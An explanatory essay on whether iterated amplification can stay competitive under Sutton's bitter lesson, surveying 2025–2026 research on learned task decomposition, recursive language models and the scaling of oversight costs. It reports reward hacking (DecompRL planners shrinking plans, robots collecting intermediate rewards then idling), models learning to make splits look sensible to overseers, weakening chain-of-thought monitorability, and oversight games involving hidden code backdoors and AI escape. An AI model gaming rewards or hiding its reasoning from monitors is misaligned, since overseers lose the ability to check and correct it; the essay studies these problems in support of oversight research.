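The reply defeats premise 1 as a reason to stop having people decide what counts as a good answer. The history behind that premise comes from tasks where the measure of success was already settled, and more computation can't determine how much one passenger's time should count against another's. The reply doesn't defeat premise 1 for factual subquestions, where people may be using a worse method than a model could learn.

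Premise 2 survives this reply, since H still builds in human ways of splitting questions. Premise 3 survives too. If people can barely agree on which of two research proposals is better, a system that depends on their judgement may stop improving early. Splitting the judgement into parts might let the system improve further, but none of the 2026 experiments tested this. The experiments support the need for human oversight in some form, which a developer could provide through ratings, debates between AI systems or written principles instead of amplification.

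Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on the task. The rival may be clearly stronger where a proxy is hard to game or where judgement carries over well from checkable work. Elsewhere, it is stronger only on its own measure, although that could still satisfy premise 5 if buyers see only that measure.

Developers could respond by giving people a smaller role. In the transit example, models trained on past results could forecast passenger numbers, delays and costs, while H decides how much each matters. This version of amplification would drop the human methods most vulnerable to the bitter lesson, but people would still make the judgements for which the lesson provides no replacement.

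## Fixed, imitated and learned decomposition

People could still judge what matters while a model works out how to split the question. How much human structure remains in amplification then depends on how the model learns to split questions.

Suppose a city has 50,000 letters about a transit plan and wants to know the most common complaint in each district. Human control over the split comes in five grades:

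- **Fixed:** A programmer writes the procedure, which asks a helper to label the complaint in each letter and then counts the labels by district.
- **Prompted:** Developers show a model a few examples of how people split similar questions, and the model writes a procedure for this one.
- **Imitated:** A model trains on thousands of transcripts of people splitting questions, as the human-predictor H' does.
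- **Approved:** A model tries many ways of splitting, and training rewards those that an overseer judges sensible, whatever answer they lead to.
- **Outcome-trained:** A model tries many ways of splitting, and training rewards those that lead to the right final answer.

The bitter lesson applies most directly to fixed decomposition, because extra computation can improve the labels but not the procedure. An exact rule, like the one for permutation powering, is an exception because it cannot be improved. Fixed decomposition barely weakens oversight, since a person can inspect the procedure once and know that the system will follow it.

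When models are prompted with example decompositions, a stronger model can write a better decomposition, so the bitter lesson applies only to the extent that the examples limit the model to human habits. A person can still read the decomposition, but has to read a new one for every question.

The bitter lesson applies to imitation because more computation makes the copy more accurate but doesn't make the people it copies any better at splitting up tasks. Oversight also loses some human alertness when the copy, H', replaces a person. A person might notice that half the letters came from a single campaign and change the procedure, while H' might carry on with the usual one.

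When an overseer only has to approve the model's ways of splitting a question, the model can discover splits that nobody would have thought of. The bitter lesson then applies to the overseer's ability to recognise good splits, because training won't reinforce a very good split that looks pointless. Oversight also becomes harder because the model learns to make its splits look sensible. Google DeepMind's MONA rewards actions based on approval in roughly this way, but its experiments did not involve delegating questions to helpers.

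The bitter lesson doesn't count against splits learned by training on outcomes, which are close to what Sutton recommends. But people may no longer be able to understand the parts. Suppose copies of the model learn that some unnamed feature of the letters helps predict the right totals. One copy might send another a request to count the "type 7" letters, and both would handle it correctly because they trained together. An official couldn't tell whether "type 7" meant complaints about fares or a feature that predicted the totals only in the training letters.

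### How a recursive language model works

A recursive language model is a language model that writes code to call copies of itself on pieces of a long text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced the method in December 2025. With the city's letters, it would work like this:

1. The software stores all the letters as data in a programming environment. Instead of reading them, the model receives their total length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest.
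2. The model writes code. It might divide the letters into batches of 100 and ask a fresh copy to label the complaints in each batch.
3. The environment runs the code and saves the copies' answers as new data. The model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints.
4. The model writes more code, perhaps to count the labels or repeat a batch that went wrong. It continues until it stores a final answer.

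A few lines of code can launch any number of these calls. Comparing every pair among 1,000 letters would take about 500,000 calls, which a short loop can make. An agent that has to write out each request in words can delegate only a few.

This is close to an amplification step in which a model takes H's place, but the basic method has no distillation step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper. CodeQA has questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires considering nearly every pair of entries. All scores are out of 100.

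| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text stored as data, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of helpers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model, which could not take in all of it at once. Given the same text in a file, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the recursive model with one level of helpers. Delegation mattered most on the two OOLONG tests, where nearly every entry affects the answer.

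More levels of helpers did not always improve scores. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. It made more coding errors than GPT-5, and extra levels gave it more chances to make them.

### What human examples still add

These models belong to the prompted grade because people wrote instructions that encourage them to delegate and suggest ways to divide a text. On OOLONG, adding example runs to the instructions greatly improved both GPT-5's first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one made success more likely.

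Hints about how to split a particular kind of problem mattered even more on LongCoT-mini, a test of problems whose parts depend on each other. The table shows the percentage that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, no hints | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
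| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive method did much worse than the plain model in mathematics and computer science, so the ability to delegate was not enough on its own. Adding advice about how to split problems raised the overall score by 15 points, which is good evidence that such advice can help a capable model. But GPT-5.2 had not been trained as a recursive model, so the hints may have compensated for that lack of training. If the bitter lesson holds here, training will eventually replace them.

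Zhang and colleagues took a small step in that direction by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 runs of a much larger model. Its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. Unlike H', which would learn from people, it learned from another model. The researchers also discarded runs that scored zero, so results had already influenced which ways of splitting tasks the small model learned.

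### Generalising to unfamiliar tasks

In a late 2026 follow-up from MIT, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used reinforcement learning to train a recursive model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They trained only the main model's part of each run, which was mostly splitting the task and combining the results. The recursive model's scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its training scores, while the same model without a recursive setup improved less.

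Their explanation is that each call can look familiar even when the whole task does not. A helper that labels 100 letters has the same job whether the city received 1,000 letters or 50,000. The skill also carried over to new subjects that needed the same kind of split. For example, a model trained to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

Training on the short tasks helped only slightly on tasks that needed a different kind of decomposition. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, from 46.1 to 48.5.

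To do better, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark. Claude worked out a good procedure for splitting up each benchmark's tasks, then built practice tasks with different content that the same procedure would solve. Reinforcement learning on the practice tasks raised the average to 52.9. Training the model to imitate runs that followed the procedures raised it to 58.5, and the resulting model needed about a third as many turns as the original.

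Copying good splits beat discovering them from results on average, though each approach won on four of the eight benchmarks. This somewhat supports imitated decomposition, but a model rather than a person chose the procedures. The practice tasks were also designed to resemble the benchmarks, so the jump to 58.5 doesn't show that the model could split a wholly unfamiliar problem.

A further experiment joined four tasks into a chain, so that the model had to solve each before it could see the next. The trained model completed 55.2 per cent of the chains. Hinting that it should pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2 per cent. The strategy helped only after the model was trained on examples of it, which raised the completion rate to 77.5 per cent.

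### Where Sutton's argument may stop

Recursive models also contain some human structure, because their designers, rather than training, limit each helper to its own subproblem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that this restriction helps little on familiar tasks but a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

They start from a standard result about learning. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule f that fits n training examples, and describing f takes |f| bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most:

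( |f| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

If a designer replaces a specialised set of rules with one a million times larger, picking out a rule takes only about 20 more bits, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Generality therefore requires only a few more examples, which is Sutton's point. Yang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary model that reads its whole chain of thought can reproduce the recursive method with a network only a constant factor larger.

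However, the result covers only new examples of the same kind. On other tasks, the shortest rule that fitted the training data may be a shortcut. For example, if an earlier number in the chain of thought usually equalled the answer during training, a model that sees the whole chain may learn to copy that number, while a helper that never sees it can't.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training small networks to work out nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. On expressions no longer than the longest training examples, both kinds of network were more than 99 per cent accurate. On expressions 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive network's accuracy was 99.6 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the one given everything. Beyond five times the training length, the figures were 76.4 and 9.7 per cent.

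Isolation may therefore be like built-in symmetry in the molecular experiments, a human choice that remains useful. That is encouraging for amplification, whose helpers also see only their own questions. But in this experiment the function definitions supplied the correct splits. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training, so it doesn't help with new kinds of subproblem or with finding a good split.

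### A model that judges its own subtasks

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERA, a method for training one model to split tasks, solve the parts and judge the results. Lyu, Li and colleagues developed it because a program can often check a finished task but not the subtasks that a model invents.

Before it delegates a subtask, the model writes a rubric whose weights add up to 1. Afterwards, another copy of the model scores the helper's work against the rubric, or gives it zero if the helper did not complete the subtask. Suppose the subtask is to bring three planks to a workshop, with a weight of 0.7 for the planks and 0.3 for leaving the tools where others can use them. A helper that brings every plank but leaves only half the tools in place scores 0.85. The model has to set the criteria in advance so that it can't fit them to what the helper did.

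A model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to give itself high scores. Lyu and colleagues therefore used outside checks to train the criteria. They ran the same subtask several times, used a program or another language model to identify which runs succeeded, and rewarded criteria that scored successful runs clearly above failed ones.

Splitting has its own reward, which depends on how much of a successful task each delegation covered:

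r = R · (lowest-level subtasks under this delegation / all lowest-level subtasks)

R is the result of the whole task. If the task succeeds (R = 1), a delegation that covers three of the eight lowest-level subtasks earns 0.375. If the task fails (R = 0), every delegation earns nothing.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two text-based environments and compared SERA with an earlier recursive method that marks each helper's work only as pass or fail. SERA raised average success from 68.93 to 74.31 per cent on TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game, and from 51.93 to 65.07 per cent on TextWorld-Sync, where several agents share an environment.

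The reward for splitting helped only in the shared environment. Without it, success there fell to 60.26 per cent overall, and from 22.86 to 5.43 per cent on the hardest tasks. In the crafting game, success was slightly higher without it. Training the criteria mattered more. Without that training, success in the shared environment was only 51.10 per cent, no better than with the earlier method.

This design is useful to overseers because its criteria are in ordinary words. A person could read them before the helper starts and reject a subtask that makes no sense, which would move SERA towards the approved grade. In the shared environment, SERA also needed only about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge as the earlier method. But the reward for splitting depends on success and the number of subtasks, not on whether anyone understands them. Lyu and colleagues warn that the model's scores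 could drift from real success, and they haven't tested the method where reliable outside checks are scarce.

### When training removes the parts

Meta's *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write programs in pieces. One copy of the model plans a program as a list of functions, each with a short description. A second copy writes several versions of every function without seeing the others. The system then combines the versions into complete programs and runs them on tests.

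Choosing one of k versions for each of n functions gives k^n possible programs. With six functions and eight versions of each, the model writes 48 function versions, which can be combined into 262,144 programs. Training sampled 512 combinations per plan and rewarded the model when programs passed all the tests. It first updated the planner while the function writer stayed fixed, then updated the function writer while the planner stayed fixed.

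The method helped only with a lot of computation. When a 7-billion-parameter model could write 5,000 tokens per problem, DecompRL solved 18 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 29 per cent for the standard method that DeepSeek used for R1. With 50,000 tokens, DecompRL led by 40 per cent to 38, and with 500,000 it led by 48 to 44. Splitting made each attempt less accurate, because the functions were written separately and had to fit together, but it allowed many more attempts for the same number of tokens.

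During training, the planner began to use fewer functions. In the extreme case, a plan has only one function, which is ordinary programming. Decugis and colleagues call this trend a form of reward hacking. They could slow it, but when they rewarded the model for larger plans, it exploited that reward instead.

The shorter plans still earned their reward by producing programs that passed the tests. Shrinking the plan counts as hacking only if developers wanted the split for its own sake. In DecompRL, they wanted it because larger plans did better with large budgets. In amplification, they also want it because people oversee the system by following the parts. Rewarding results does not encourage the model to keep parts for oversight, and in DecompRL the parts began to disappear before they could become unreadable.

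Outcome training doesn't always have this effect. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the weaker model learned to delegate less and rely more on code, while the stronger one made more than twice as many calls to helpers. Developers who reward only results therefore can't count on a particular amount of decomposition.

### Splits that a better model writes

A fixed split can also come from a model. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained robots in simulated kitchens on long tasks such as packing lunch. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 divided each task into subtasks that the simulator could check. For packing lunch, the subtasks were opening the box, adding the chicken and the apple in either order, and closing the box. The robot earned a reward for each subtask, but only after it had finished the subtasks that had to come first. As with credit for fixed subtasks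 in language-model training, the split was used to set rewards, and the robot had to work out its own movements.

The robots succeeded on 49.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 41.5 per cent for the best competing method. When a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the splits instead, success fell to 45.7 per cent, still above the competing method. The drop suggests that a more capable model writes more useful splits. If so, a fixed split can benefit from growing computation, as long as a model writes it rather than a person. The evidence is thin, since this was a single comparison and the weaker model's splits did slightly better on tasks of medium length.

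Splitting tasks too finely lowered the success rate, which was 40.2 per cent with no intermediate rewards, 50.4 per cent with an average of five per task, and 37.6 per cent with 52. Very fine splits rewarded movements that were poor indicators of progress and increased the total reward available for partial work. Some robots collected their intermediate rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

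The robots also remained poor at tasks that combined skills in ways they hadn't practised. They succeeded on 4.8 per cent of these after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.5 per cent before.

### Training on parts does not teach combining them

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) suggests why new combinations are hard. It compared training on separate skills with training on tasks that combine them. A separate skill might be inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model's reward depended only on its final answer.

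With the same number of training steps, training on sequences of operations improved performance on sequences and worked about as well for single operations as training on those alone, which carried over poorly to sequences. The gap was widest when a task branched and the model later had to merge the results. Every version of the model could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the one trained on them separately scored nearly zero on large combined tasks.

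The paper explains this with a bound on how often a combined task fails:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how well practice on them covered the situations that arise in a combined task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. If a model gets 1 per cent of single operations wrong and practice covered a 30-step task perfectly, it could still fail up to 30 per cent of the time. C is larger if some situations were rare in practice, and if they never occurred, the bound doesn't limit the failure rate. Practice on sequences also trains single operations, because a model can't complete a sequence correctly without getting its first step right (assuming that later steps can't repair the mistake).

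These models were small and worked mostly on artificial tasks, though a pilot test in which models called software tools showed the same pattern. Combined training helped only modestly with tasks that needed new skills.

For amplification, the finding is a reason not to assume that training helpers on small, checkable questions will lead to good answers to large ones. The 2018 design partly avoids this mistake, because X trains on whole questions and H' learns both to ask for subanswers and to combine them. But H' could still fail when stronger helpers return answers unlike any in its transcripts.

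Giving each part to a fresh helper should also make the problem smaller. The model trained by He and colleagues had to carry every intermediate result through a single chain of thought. The recursive models succeeded on longer tasks partly because their helpers didn't have to do this. When those helpers could already do the parts, it was enough to train mostly the splitting and combining. Developers may therefore gain more from training models to combine parts than from perfecting each part.

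### Rescue or replacement

Learned splitting could rescue amplification by making premise 2 false. Christiano and colleagues always expected X to suggest subquestions once it was good enough. People would still build in some structure, such as fresh copies, isolated questions and answers passed as text, but this is closer to Sutton's meta-methods than to knowledge of medicine or transit. With X suggesting the splits, people would only have to recognise a good one, which is often easier than inventing it. For example, city officials might never think to ask how many letters came from a single campaign, but they would see at once why the question matters if X suggested it.

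The objection is that nearly all the measured gains from learned decomposition came on tasks whose final result could be checked. DecompRL had program tests, SERA had feedback from the environment on the whole task, and the recursive models had benchmark answers. Economic policy has no comparable check. Developers could reward decompositions for their results on a proxy, but that would be outcome training with helpers, and it would bring back reward hacking.

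A possible middle course is to reward a model for results while it learns to split checkable tasks, then use it to propose splits for uncheckable ones, with people approving each proposal. This would still be amplification, because human judgement would define a good answer on the tasks that matter. It depends on the model's skill at splitting tasks carrying over to new ones. In the 2026 experiments, the skill carried over well when the new task had a familiar structure and poorly when it didn't. A policy question is likely to have an unfamiliar structure.

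The approved grade therefore looks like the best version for amplification to adopt. People no longer have to invent splits, but premise 3 still holds in a narrower form, because the system can't use a split unless people can see its value. None of these studies trained one splitter on human approval and another on results with the same amount of computation, so it is still unknown how much performance is lost by keeping the parts understandable.

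## Whether the cost of human structure grows or shrinks with scale

Keeping the parts of a task understandable lowers performance, and developers deciding whether to accept that loss need to know how it changes as systems grow. A loss that looks small in an experiment today could stay small, grow steadily, or become impossible to overcome.

### Three shapes of penalty

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the rival method's error rate depends on its training computation C as follows:

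rival's error = C^(−0.5)

A hundred times more computation then cuts the error to a tenth. Amplification could do worse in three ways:

- Constant factor: error = (C/4)^(−0.5). Amplification needs four times as much computation as the rival at every scale.
- Worse exponent: error = C^(−0.4). Extra computation helps amplification less than it helps the rival. Matching a rival that used C takes C^1.25, or C^0.25 times as much.
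- Error floor: error = 0.01 + C^(−0.5). Some mistakes remain however long training lasts, perhaps because H always overlooks the same consideration.

The last three columns show how many times the rival's computation amplification would need to reach the same error.

| Rival's computation | Rival's error | Constant factor | Worse exponent | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
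| 2,500 | 0.02 | 4 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 4 | 10 | No amount is enough |
| 10^8 | 0.0001 | 4 | 100 | No amount is enough |

Of these penalties, the error floor matters least at small scale and most at large scale. It implies the strong conclusion that some abilities are out of reach, while a constant factor only slows amplification.

How much a worse exponent matters depends on what people need. At 10^4 units of computation, amplification would make about 1.5 more mistakes per hundred answers than the rival, and at 10^8 only about 0.05 more. If one mistake in a thousand is acceptable, amplification can reach that accuracy with about 32 times the rival's computation. But a trading firm that profits only by being more accurate than its competitors needs a low ratio of mistakes, and that ratio grows from 2.5 to 6.3 over the same range.

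Some costs might hardly grow with scale. For example, if H' needed the same number of human transcripts at every scale, their price would shrink as a share of the total cost, as Christiano wants. But harder questions may need more transcripts.

The twofold increase in computation in the 2018 experiments looks like a constant factor, but those tasks had exact or nearly exact rules for splitting them, so there was little reason for a floor to appear. Human structure can also improve the exponent, as built-in symmetry did for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular networks.

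### From extra computation to years of delay

A constant factor becomes a delay if the available computation keeps growing. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a method that needs k times as much computation reaches the same performance later by:

delay in years = log(k) / log(g)

With computation growing fourfold each year, a method that needs four times as much is one year behind, and a method that needs twice as much is six months behind. The delay is longer when computation grows more slowly. At 38 per cent a year, the rate at which chess programs' computing power grew in the records that Thompson and colleagues studied, a method that needs four times as much is 4.3 years behind.

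With the worse exponent, amplification falls further behind its rival as computation grows. If computation increases fourfold each year, amplification is 1.7 years behind when the rival reaches 10^4 units of computation and 3.3 years behind when it reaches 10^8. If amplification has an error floor, it can never match the rival once the rival's error falls below that floor.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much computation caution requires. Suppose H uses 99 of every 100 calls to check answers and one to produce them. Without distillation, this checking would multiply the computation again at every level of the tree. With distillation, each round takes at most 100 times as much computation, so the whole training run does too. If computation grows fourfold a year, that would put amplification up to 3.3 years behind. Few companies would accept such a delay voluntarily, but it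 wouldn't get longer as systems became more powerful.

### Why the cost might grow

As models get stronger, more of their best strategies may be ones that people can't follow or wouldn't approve in advance, like AlphaZero's sacrifices in chess. If the share of good strategies that people can recognise keeps falling, a system limited to approved strategies will have a worse scaling exponent or reach a point where it stops improving. But most examples so far come from games, and they don't show how fast that share would fall in a subject like economic policy.

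There is better evidence about how much models can reason without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities make a chain of thought less useful to an overseer.

Models got better at reasoning without writing out their steps as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning it predicted text more accurately. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring the chain of thought will get harder as models become more intelligent.

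Pre-training aims only to predict text well, so developers will strengthen unwritten reasoning even if they aren't trying to. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks leading companies to publish how it looks in their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the institute find that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

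Unwritten reasoning can help amplification as well as count against it. A model that is good at such reasoning should make the distillation step easier, and H could give each helper a larger piece of work and make fewer calls.

However, more capable models also make it easier to solve problems without decomposition. If a model can solve a problem in one go, splitting it into thirty questions takes thirty calls and may gain nothing except readability. When helpers take on larger pieces of work, H also sees less of how each one reached its answer, so H may need less effort to split problems but more to check answers.

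Developers may be able to recover some of the lost visibility. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The stage needs no human labels, and it avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide its plans. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with ordinary chains of thought. If one such stage is enough for a model of any size, its cost would be closer to a constant factor than to a worse scaling exponent.

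### Why the cost might shrink

Stronger models can also suggest better ways to split up a task and find more mistakes in each other's work. People then have less to devise themselves and can spend their time judging what the models produce. Recursive language models already write their own procedures for dividing up a long text.

Long projects may require delegation whichever method a developer uses. If so, the overhead of coordinating helpers doesn't count against amplification, because the rival method has it too. Suppose coordination adds 20 per cent to the resources a large project needs, and keeping the parts understandable adds another 5 per cent. The rival method then uses 1.20 units and amplification uses 1.25, or about 4 per cent more. That gap could still grow if the most efficient way of dividing the project became harder for people to follow.

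Two mathematics projects from 2026 give some idea of how well delegation can work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, took 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

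Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by keeping a shared graph that connected each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. A researcher also gave the agents direction.

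Anthropic then repeated the task without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. It ran 1,000 agents on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, gave them general tools such as a shared database, and told one agent to divide the work among the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours with about a third as many output tokens as the original team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

The bitter lesson would predict that the purpose-built platform would become unnecessary. Delegation was still needed, and the agents worked out most of the details. But the comparison wasn't clean, because the agents were running a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the earlier team had already proved. They also received a list of 60 statements to prove, of which 59 were milestones on the way to the theorem, so they didn't have to find the main stages themselves.

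The other project concerned the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of them is complete takes up about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

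Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used much more human structure in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, following the original proof and giving the agents an initial blueprint. Mathematicians had spent decades working out how to divide the problem, and their division was still useful to a very large number of agents. The result fits Rogers's point that AI systems can depend heavily on human knowledge even when engineers add little of their own.

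Lean verified every part of both projects, so a bad split could waste time but couldn't lead the agents to accept a false theorem. Nobody had to read millions of lines to trust the result. The projects are therefore good evidence that delegation can scale, but much weaker evidence that it can scale in a form people can follow.

Lean's checks also exposed a danger for amplification. While translating the classification, a famous proof by expert mathematicians, Axiom found 34 places where it had to depart noticeably from the published record, as well as many smaller errors. If experts can miss such problems in mathematics, H may miss more of them in a question about public policy, where no proof checker exists.

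Amplification uses a form of delegation that suits current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined requests and replies. They have more trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. A helper in amplification receives one question and returns one answer, so it avoids much of this trouble.

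### Whether overseers keep up

The argument for a shrinking cost assumes that better models will also be better at checking. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this in four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer who is hiding among them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who argue for opposite answers.
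- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI system from escaping.

Language models played both roles. The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer (E_G) and as an opponent (E_H). The chance that the overseer wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not much better opponents. In Mafia they were better at both, and skill as an overseer rose faster with general ability. So if the gap in general ability between overseer and opponent stays the same as both improve, oversight should get easier in these three games.

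In Backdoor Code, by contrast, opponents improved much faster than overseers. This was because stronger models were more likely to produce flaws that worked, not because they hid them any better.

Oversight was much less reliable when the opponent was far ahead. Engels and colleagues calculated its chance of success at a gap of 400 points in general ability, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. Even with the best number of intermediate steps, the chance was 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These rates fall further as the gap widens.

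The intermediate steps resemble rounds of amplification. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the trusted model is 400 points below the strongest one in general ability, and each point of ability adds one point of skill both as overseer and as the model overseen. If neither role has an advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 6 per cent. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, the chance of success is 50 per cent with direct oversight, rises to 58 per cent with two steps, and falls to 52 per cent with four.

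More rounds therefore help only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and even then there can be too many. Amplification tries to create that advantage by giving H several copies of the current model, which the overseers in these games didn't have. The games were also simple, and the researchers prompted models to deceive instead of training them to. They played out only single steps and calculated the rest.

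These results measure how often oversight succeeds, not how much computation it takes. If a wider gap forces H to reject or recheck more of the work, the competitiveness penalty will grow. If H and the helpers improve together, the penalty might shrink on tasks that resemble Debate but not on tasks that resemble Backdoor Code.

### Forecasts of the whole penalty

In 2019 Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, doubted that a safe distillation step could compete. He estimated how much longer it would take to build a highly capable system safely by amplification than to build one as fast as possible, assuming OpenAI attempted each project on $10 million a year and nothing else in the world changed.

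| Time needed for the safe version | Ofer's probability that this is enough |
|---|---|
| The same time | 0.1% |
| 1.1 times as long | 3% |
| 1.2 times as long | 3% |
| 1.5 times as long | 4% |
| 2 times as long | 5% |
| 5 times as long | 10% |
| 10 times as long | 30% |
| 100 times as long | 60% |

This leaves a 40 per cent chance that even a hundred times as long would not be enough. Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach available, but expected it to need help from government policy.

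He defined amplification narrowly, with a distillation step that uses only supervised learning (learning from examples) and whatever is needed to make that learning safe. This definition excludes the process-based rewards that Christiano preferred in 2023. His estimates mostly concern the cost of safe distillation and give little evidence about whether people split tasks badly.

Christiano had been much more hopeful. In 2017 he saw a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as capable as the best of their kind. The discussion didn't settle who was closer to the truth, and one participant doubted that early research could settle it. Little progress on a safety method may mean that the task is too hard, that the method is wrong, or that the researchers started too early.

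Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* makes a more modest claim about safe AI in general. It compares a careful project that is still hurrying with one that cuts every possible corner, and proposes that the careful one will take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if the reckless one takes ten, the careful one would take at least twelve. This estimate is only a minimum, and it doesn't separate the time added by human structure from the time added by testing or security.

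### An experiment to measure the penalty

Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with a direct comparison:

1. Choose base models of several sizes, so that the largest training run uses at least a thousand times as much computation as the smallest.
2. At each size, train one copy by amplification, with people approving how it splits questions. Train another on the best signal that would be available without amplification, such as ratings from people working alone.
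3. Train a third copy that also delegates to helpers, using the same ratings but without requiring anyone to approve its splits.
4. Give all three the same total budget, including calls to helpers, failed attempts and the price of human time.
5. Test them on questions whose true answers the researchers know but have kept out of training, such as how many passengers used a transit line that opened ten years ago.

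The third copy matters because it helps separate the cost of delegation from the cost of keeping delegation understandable. For each method, the researchers could then fit a curve of the form:

error = floor + k · C^(−γ)

If amplification and its rival differed only in k, the penalty would be a constant factor. If amplification had a lower γ, the penalty would grow with scale, and if it had a higher floor, the rival would eventually reach a level that amplification can't.

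A comparison at one scale wouldn't show whether the penalty grows with scale. In the invented example, when the rival uses 2,500 units of computation, the constant factor and the error floor would each make the structured system need four times as much. When the rival uses 100 units, the floor adds only about 23 per cent, which researchers could easily mistake for noise. Even with a long series of experiments, they could miss a floor that lies below the smallest error tested.

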